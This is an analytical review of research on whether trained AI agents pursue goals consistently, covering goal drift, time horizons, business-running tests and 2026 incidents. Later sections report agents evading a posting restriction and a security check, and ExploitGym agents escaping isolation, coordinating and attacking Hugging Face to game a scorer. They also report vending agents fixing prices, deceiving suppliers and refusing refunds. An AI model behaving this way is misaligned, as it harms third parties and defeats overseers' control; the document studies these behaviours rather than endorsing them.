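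The researchers then consider policy gradient methods, which include GRPO. If a valid route earns 1, an invalid one earns 0, and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model, each update in the simplest version is the same as imitating the model's own successful attempts. GRPO only roughly matches this, because it also makes the steps of failed attempts less probable. Training with reward adds exploration, because the model tries routes that were not in the examples and learns from those that work. In their experiments with 100 points, this improved accuracy on pairs of points the model had never trained on, while further imitation of the old examples reduced it.

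But policy gradient training also makes the model repeat itself. If one of two equally good routes happens to come up more often in a batch, the update makes it more probable, so it comes up more often again. The model kept losing variety even after it reached 100% accuracy in training, and ended with one route for each pair. An agent with a single route looks consistent but has few alternatives if that route closes. In the experiments, accuracy on new pairs began to fall as variety disappeared.

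A penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves variety at a price. Wang and colleagues show that training then settles where each next step has either no probability or one proportional to

*q*₀ *e*^(*p*/*λ*),

where *q*₀ is its probability in the starting model, *p* is the chance that it belongs to a valid route, and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives a good step only 1% and a dead end 99%. If *λ* is 0.1, the good step rises to over 99%. If *λ* is 0.5, it reaches only about 7%. A strong penalty therefore protects good habits and bad ones alike.

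Q-learning, which is common in game-playing but rare for language models, estimates how much reward each possible next step will lead to. In this task it failed completely when only the final result earned reward. The method bases its estimate for each step on the estimate for the best step after it. Because the model got no penalty when it took an impossible step, the estimates for different steps towards a target all became the same. When the researchers added a penalty for each impossible step, the method learned the map and kept several valid routes. So Q-learning learned to plan in this task only when it got feedback on individual steps as well as on the outcome.

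Most of the experiments used a single-layer model, so they are stronger evidence of what these methods can do than of what happens inside a large model. Still, exploration and loss of variety could help explain why trained agents can be good at reaching goals but poor at changing their approach.

### The pull of a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a full-sized language model in a world almost as simple. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved one square at a time through a grid drawn in text. It made more mistakes in grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which counts against the idea that the model relied on habits such as usually going right.

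In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the goal and the agent had to fetch a key. It succeeded in all 100 attempts. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, now useless. The agent still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key.

In another version, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% in the same grid without the key.

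Langosco and colleagues' agent, which hoarded keys, and GPT-OSS-20B both treated keys as worth having for themselves rather than as a means to something else. Langosco and colleagues' agent learned this from its rewards. Arghal and colleagues suspect that GPT-OSS-20B learned that keys bring progress in games, and that the goal in its instructions did not fully suppress this association. They tested only the finished model, so they cannot say which stage of training was responsible.

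They also trained probes to reconstruct the model's own map of the grid from its activations. The maps got roughly 70% of squares right and placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been correct on these maps. Many apparent lapses may therefore have been sensible attempts to reach the goal using an inaccurate map.

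The probes also predicted the agent's next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing, which suggests the agent had a rough plan. The evidence is weaker than for chess or Sokoban because changing activations in a single layer did not reliably change what the agent did.

### When a model works out the better action and does not take it

A more puzzling failure occurs when the model has the right answer but acts on something else. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein et al., 2025) studied this with a row of buttons that give random rewards. The player has 50 presses to get the largest total, so it must balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better.

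A well-known solution scores each button by its average payout plus a bonus for uncertainty. A standard bonus is √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of times the player has pressed that button. Suppose one button has averaged 0.5 over 20 presses and another 0.4 over two. Their scores are about 1.06 and 2.16, so the player should press the second. The player should try any unpressed button before either of them.

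The researchers asked Gemma 2, a language model from Google, to write out this method, calculate the scores and then act on them. The largest version identified the right button in 87% of cases. When its calculation was right, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. When free to play as it liked, it tried only about 65% of ten buttons and then stopped exploring.

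After training on rewards, the smallest version tried 12% more of the buttons, and both trained versions lost less compared with an ideal player, though they still explored too little. Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. Their support for this is indirect, because they measured the gap in the largest version before any training and then trained the two smaller ones.

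Two other methods worked better. Giving the model an extra reward for each new button during training raised the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%. This bonus was in effect a hand-made curiosity drive, and it helped because payouts alone did not train the model to explore well. Imitating an expert that used the scoring method brought the model close to the expert's results, so on this task the model learned more from copying a strategic player than from outcome reward. However, the models were small by current standards, and the researchers call for tests on larger ones.

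Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure such a gap directly, using GPT-OSS-20B in a grid with a key and a locked door. Their measure is

*R* = max over *a*′ of E[*V*(*a*′)] − E[*V*(*a*)],

where *a* is the action the agent took, *V* is the value of the position an action leads to, and E is the average over the positions where the agent might be, weighted by its beliefs. For example, suppose an agent's beliefs give an 80% chance that going up is worth 1 and going left is worth nothing, and a 20% chance of the reverse. Going up is worth 0.8 on average and going left 0.2. If it goes left, the gap is 0.6. If it goes up and turns out to be wrong, the gap is zero, because it acted sensibly on what it believed.

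Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to act at once to 0.268 after it had reasoned. This is an effect of thinking before acting, and the study did not compare the model before and after training. The figures are also rough, because the researchers inferred the values from the model's choices, and these values correctly predicted only 29% of new choices before reasoning and 45% after it. Guessing among the four directions would be correct 25% of the time.

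Some of their other evidence doesn't depend on those estimates. In three cases the model walked into a wall after correctly reporting that the way was blocked. The researchers also tracked which move the model preferred as it reasoned. It switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times. In 66 of those switches, it still answered all six questions about its surroundings correctly, so losing track of those facts can't explain them.

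All this resembles Anna Salamon's example of people who know that they should exercise and don't, and even more closely resembles Bechara's patients, who understood the odds and kept choosing the losing decks. The causes may be different, though. Salamon blames the weakness of people's verbal reasoning, whereas GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning strongly influenced its actions. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that its second choice was correct, it switched in every case where its confidence in its first choice had been below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases even when that confidence had been at least 95%.

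A model can report information when asked but fail to use it when deciding. If the information enters its reasoning, the model often acts on it, but not always, as the button experiment shows. Training can reinforce the attempts in which the model does act on it, because the reasoning and the action are part of the same sequence of tokens. People have no equally direct way to strengthen the link between concluding that they should exercise and doing it.

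### Habits as parts and as rivals

An agent that contains simple rules may still be able to plan. The chess network has components that follow the moves of particular pieces, such as knights and rooks. Each amounts to a fixed rule about where a piece can go, and Jenner and colleagues found that the network uses these components to work out the consequences of future moves. Its look-ahead is partly made of such rules, which fits Kaj Sotala's view that shaped cognition and consequentialist reasoning are mixed.

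Other habits compete with planning. A habit of playing safe led one agent to reject winning sacrifices, and an attraction to keys drew another away from its goal. These habits are evidence against the strongest form of the argument, that rewarding outcomes produces an agent that does whatever best serves one goal. Training left them in place because they were usually right, or because the situations in which they failed almost never arose.

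These experiments are weaker evidence against the claim that trained agents will be more consistent than people. An agent that crosses maze after maze to reach an empty corner is more persistent than most people would be, but it learned the wrong goal and has no way to discover this. Of the four properties that make up strategic behaviour, the experiments most support consistency and least support searching for unfamiliar means and dropping a method that has stopped working. Go and the button game show that skill at a task does not guarantee either of the last two.

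The surviving habits matter more when an agent often meets the situations that expose them. The runner in CoinRun learned about the coin from only a few unusual levels, while KataGo still lost after training on the trick that had beaten it. The main difference is that new opponents kept searching for KataGo's remaining mistakes. An agent organising someone's accounts usually faces no such opponent. It will come across its blind spots by chance, and a longer job gives it more opportunities to do so.

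## How consistently current agents pursue goals over long tasks

Companies give language-model agents jobs that last hours or days, so how agents behave on these jobs is more direct evidence of whether trained agents pursue goals consistently than how they behave in games and puzzles.

An agent's success rate on long tasks, its consistency when it repeats the same task, and its persistence when something blocks its way are easy to confuse, but each needs its own measurement. An agent can finish many long tasks and still get different results on repeated attempts at the same one, while an agent that fails every time is completely consistent. An agent can also keep trying when blocked, whether or not it is good at the work. It could score highly on all three measures without having any goal beyond its current task.

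### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how well AI agents complete long tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals did most of these tasks, and METR takes the average time of their successful attempts as the length of each task. Each model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the length of a task to the model's chance of completing it. A model's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which it has a 50% and an 80% chance of success.

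METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent works or how far ahead it looks. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Each task has to be a single piece of work, so METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals another problem and the agent needs to know what it has already tried.

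*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on time horizons, estimated that the best models' 50% time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. The original paper attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. Reward for finishing long tasks should improve both. But developers also improved pretraining over the same years, so the trend does not show which stage of training was responsible.

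Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR had not added a later model by the start of September.

The gap between 16 hours and 3 may come largely from differences between tasks rather than from erratic behaviour. If every hour of work carried the same risk of ruining the task, an agent with a 50% chance of success at 16 hours would have an 80% chance at 16 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 5.2 hours. The actual figure is 3 hours, and one would expect a lower figure if some tasks are much harder for the agent than others of the same length. METR reports this sort of variation for GPT-5. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another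 third, and had mixed results on the rest. It was fairly consistent on most individual tasks, even though its overall success rate was near 50%.

High reliability is still a long way off. If the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*p* = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*],

where *h* is the 50% horizon, then the two figures for Mythos Preview give a *b* of about 0.83. The chance of success would reach 99% only for tasks of about four minutes. This extrapolation is very rough, since 16 hours is itself a lower bound. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

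METR's time horizons don't measure how reliable people are on the same tasks, because METR calculates a task's length from successful human attempts only. The professionals were also paid to do well-specified tasks that somebody else had chosen, whereas people drift most in projects that they set themselves and that nobody supervises. METR's tasks therefore don't test for this kind of drift in either people or agents. METR does report that agents do worse on messier work and when someone judges the result as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

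### Whether errors point the same way

Success rates do not reveal whether an agent's failures have a common direction. An agent with a stable but unwanted goal should go wrong in much the same way each time, while one with no stable goal should go wrong in many ways. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this difference by giving a model the same task at least 30 times. They split its error into two parts:

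error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around that average. The researchers define the model's error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and 1 if its errors average out to the correct result.

Suppose an agent ought to price a drink at $2.00. The table shows four agents that set the price many times.

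| Prices the agent sets | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $2.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| $1.50 or $2.50, equally often | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| $2.00 or $2.60, equally often | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| $1.90 or $2.30, equally often | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

The agent in the last row is better than the one above it because its average price is closer to $2.00 and its prices vary less. Its error-incoherence is still higher, because its bias has shrunk by more than its variance. A model's error-incoherence can therefore rise even as its behavior becomes steadier.

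Hägele and colleagues used related measures for multiple-choice questions and for programming tasks, where they recorded which tests each solution passed. In all the models they studied (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family), error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning or more actions. Because question difficulty alone could explain this, the researchers also compared each model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

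Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors than smaller ones at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, a larger share of their remaining error was consistent, but on the hardest questions, variance made up at least as large a share as it did for smaller models. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seem to have learned what to aim for before they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. But the models learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't test what outcome rewards do.

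Averaging *E* answers to the same question reduces the variance to about 1/*E* of that of a single answer. An agent working on a task can rarely do this, because actions such as emailing a supplier can't be averaged.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems may sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue an unwanted goal consistently. Their results support the first claim better than the second, because variance can come from lack of skill as well as from lack of a stable goal. A beginner at darts who always aims for the bullseye scatters darts all over the board, and so does someone who picks a new target before every throw. The questions in the study had correct answers, and a model that gets a difficult chemistry question wrong in five different ways may have been trying to answer correctly every time.

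The comparison of long and short attempts is similarly ambiguous, because longer reasoning might be either a cause or a result of a model losing its way. The measure also compares separate attempts, so it would give a high score to an agent that chose a different aim in each attempt and pursued it to the end. And the models date from 2025, before agents could do tasks as long as those in METR's latest results.

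The researchers recognise another limit. They think their tasks were well specified, but they expect that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias will dominate as models improve, because a better model makes fewer random mistakes in pursuing whatever training rewarded.

### Keeping an assigned goal under pressure

Goal-drift experiments measure how far an agent departs from its goal within one long attempt. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions and then pressured them towards a competing one. In one simulation, the agent manages an investment fund and must maximise profit, while news reports and messages from colleagues urge it to invest in companies with low emissions. According to the abstract, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than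 100,000 tokens. But all the models drifted to some extent, and they drifted more as the record of the task grew and they became more likely to continue patterns in it.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment test with newer models. They measured drift at each step as

0.5 − 0.5 × (*S* − *M*)/*T*,

where *S* is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, *M* is the money in stocks that serve the competing one, and *T* is the total budget. An agent with 70% of its money in profitable stocks and 30% in the environmental ones would score 0.3. Only the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted noticeably over 30 steps. All the others stayed at or very near zero, among them GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

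The newer models kept to their goal much less reliably when they took over from a model that had already drifted. The researchers let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps, then handed the fund to another model with the same instructions and the full record of what had happened. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably.

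Some of these lapses resemble human ones. In another test, the agent had to reduce emissions until it passed a threshold and then pursue profit. GPT-4o-mini again went first, and the newer models took over some time after the threshold. Most of them correctly put each new quarter's money into profitable stocks but kept the old environmental holdings. The gym members who stopped going but kept paying made much the same mistake. For an agent, though, part of the cause can be an ambiguous instruction. In the simpler handover test, GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the instructions explicitly counted stocks it already held as part of the budget.

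Agents can also fail by persisting with a goal after their instructions change. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its instructions to make lowering emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the ordinary version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. An observer who knew only the original instructions would have thought them single-minded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched on usually changed goals, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

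These results suggest that some agents stay on course partly because they continue the pattern of their earlier actions, as one would expect of a system first trained to predict text. This keeps them consistent while those actions serve the goal, but once an agent makes a mistake, the mistake becomes part of the pattern it continues. A person who breaks a diet on Tuesday and then abandons it for the rest of the week does something similar, though perhaps for different reasons.

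All the goals in these experiments came from the agent's instructions, so the results concern how well agents stick to assigned goals, not how they pursue goals of their own. The settings are also artificial. Menon and colleagues found that inherited drift had a quite different effect in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* criticises the earlier experiments for relying on static, synthetic situations, and instead tracks how coding agents break explicit rules during realistic programming work.

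### Running a business for a year

Running a business tests more of what Anna Salamon meant by acting strategically, because the owner has to find suppliers, compare prices and notice what isn't selling. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. Each job, such as ordering stock or setting a price, was easy, but performance often deteriorated over a long run, and every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery dates, forgot what they had ordered, or got caught in "meltdown" loops about some side issue and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection to when the agent's memory filled up, so a shortage of memory does not explain them well.

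Current models seldom fail this way. In the version of the test now in use, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money while dealing with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. In September 2026, Andon Labs, which created the test, ranked GPT-6 Astra first on its *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with an average of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 second with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) then added results for GPT-6 Sol ($14,428), Grok 4.7 ($10,537) and Claude Opus 5.5 ($9,235).

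Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000. The best agent therefore earned about a quarter of what might be possible. Because the $63,000 was calculated without having people run the machine for a year, it is a better guide to how much agents could still improve than to how a real shopkeeper would do.

Recent models fail more from poor judgement than from losing track of the task. GPT-5.1, for example, trusted its suppliers too much. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, it paid one supplier before receiving the order details, and the supplier had gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each.

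Newer models don't always do better either. Petersson (2026), in *Vending-Bench*, a talk with the same title as the paper, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 earned less than the older Opus 4.7, which surprised Andon Labs. Petersson connects the result for Opus 4.8 with Anthropic's statement that it had removed a part of training intended to develop business skills. Nobody has isolated the cause, but if he is right, the result supports the premise that training on outcomes matters. It would also suggest that the benefit is specific, since a more capable model was worse at running a business without that training.

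The agents have started using tactics that nobody asked for. In versions of the test where agents compete, some formed cartels to fix prices. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy not to mention duplicate deliveries. These agents were actively searching for effective means, which seemed to be the weakest property of the simpler agents, but all their tactics served the assigned goal of a larger bank balance. Some models also noticed that the customers were simulated, and Claude Fable 5 gave that as a reason not to pay a refund, so the models might treat real customers differently.

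Even in these runs, an agent can keep changing its mind. Petersson shows Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning about a $3.50 refund that it had promised a customer but not sent. It decided not to pay, thought that this was dishonest, decided to ignore the customer, decided to pay after all because answering her emails would cost more, and then reconsidered again to concentrate on finding cheaper suppliers.

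Andon Labs has also let agents run real businesses. A café in Stockholm lost about $6,000 in a few months under Gemini 3.1 Pro, before counting fixed costs. The agent ordered too much, and when a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, it explained how to get a barista to apply it. A radio station run by Claude Opus 4.8 attracted listeners and sold advertising, but the agent spent the income almost as soon as it arrived, partly on new songs. Petersson saw little sign of long-term investment. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own businesses. In early December 2026, its list included eight that had made between zero and four sales each and lost between $18 and $503. New businesses often lose money at first, so these losses are weaker evidence about the agents than the café's.

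The radio station illustrates the difference between running for a long time and planning far ahead. An agent can work for months by dealing with each day as it comes, without ever giving up anything now for a later benefit. But the station's spending could also have come from ignorance about how radio stations grow. *AutoVend* (2026) observes that the final outcome of a business test generally reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

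### What agents do when something is in the way

The clearest evidence of persistence in 2026 came from incidents in which agents went too far. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that the company built to work by itself for very long periods. When this model ran into a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models stopped and went back to the user.

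In one case the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the model followed the benchmark's instructions, which said to submit results on a public website. The system it was running on was supposed to prevent this, but the model spent about an hour looking for a way past the restriction and found one. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another case, the model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and kept trying after a security check blocked its first attempt.

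Both cases look like dogged pursuit of an assigned task. The published results were the ones the benchmark required, and the solutions would have helped with the problem the user had set. In the second case, the model told the user that it was avoiding the security check. An agent with a secret goal would have had good reason to hide this, although the disclosure doesn't prove that the model had no such goal.

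OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long attempts. So a model could pursue its objective with extreme persistence while forgetting the limits on how to reach it. Training that rewards only the final result could well cause this, because forgetting a restriction doesn't necessarily lower the score. OpenAI reports that training the model to remember instructions kept it within bounds for longer. The company paused internal access to the model, added a monitoring system that reviews the whole course of a task, and then restored limited access. It had seen no serious evasion of its safeguards in the weeks since.

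In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Reuters, 2026). According to the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is evidence of overreach, but it is unclear from the report whether the model overstepped its authority to finish the user's task or to serve some aim of its own.

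The agents' motives are better documented in a much larger incident. In July, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

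Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had accidentally been given an impossible task, because the flaw they had to exploit could not be exploited. An agent that cared only about doing the task as intended could have reported that it was impossible, but these agents tried to get the scoring program to pass them anyway. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Their behavior fits pursuing reward better than pursuing the assigned goal, though the two are hard to separate in a test whose whole point is to satisfy a scorer.

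The agents' behavior fits less well with the idea that each cared only about its own score. To get information for the others, some joined experiments that could have made them fail their own task. They may have done this partly because some of them believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. Even so, they spent their remaining effort on a common project. One agent took over the work of another with the same task, became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. The project therefore did not depend on any single agent, and it continued for days because the plans were in the shared messages.

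Of the events of 2026, this comes closest to a goal that extends beyond one agent's episode. But the goal was to pass the test the agents were taking, and their activity declined as their runs ended. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they had goals for the following month. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of the report, also mentions one agent that judged the attack to be malicious and refused to take part. The investigators relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes to examine over a thousand very long transcripts, so their understanding of the agents' reasons is incomplete.

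It is harder to say whether outcome-based training caused this persistence. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025), an early study of the general question, gave models written scenarios with chances to pursue instrumental goals, such as copying themselves or avoiding shutdown, which would help with almost any aim. Models trained heavily by reinforcement learning took these chances more often than models tuned mainly to people's preferences. But the models also differed in size, data and developer, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of training. All of them are now old, and what a model does in a written scenario is weak evidence of what it would do over several days of work.

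The incidents also don't show whether reinforcement learning strengthened the misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular runs did so, and whether the misbehaviour appeared suddenly. The researchers would need to test the same model on the same obstacle before and after each run, and only the developers have the earlier versions.
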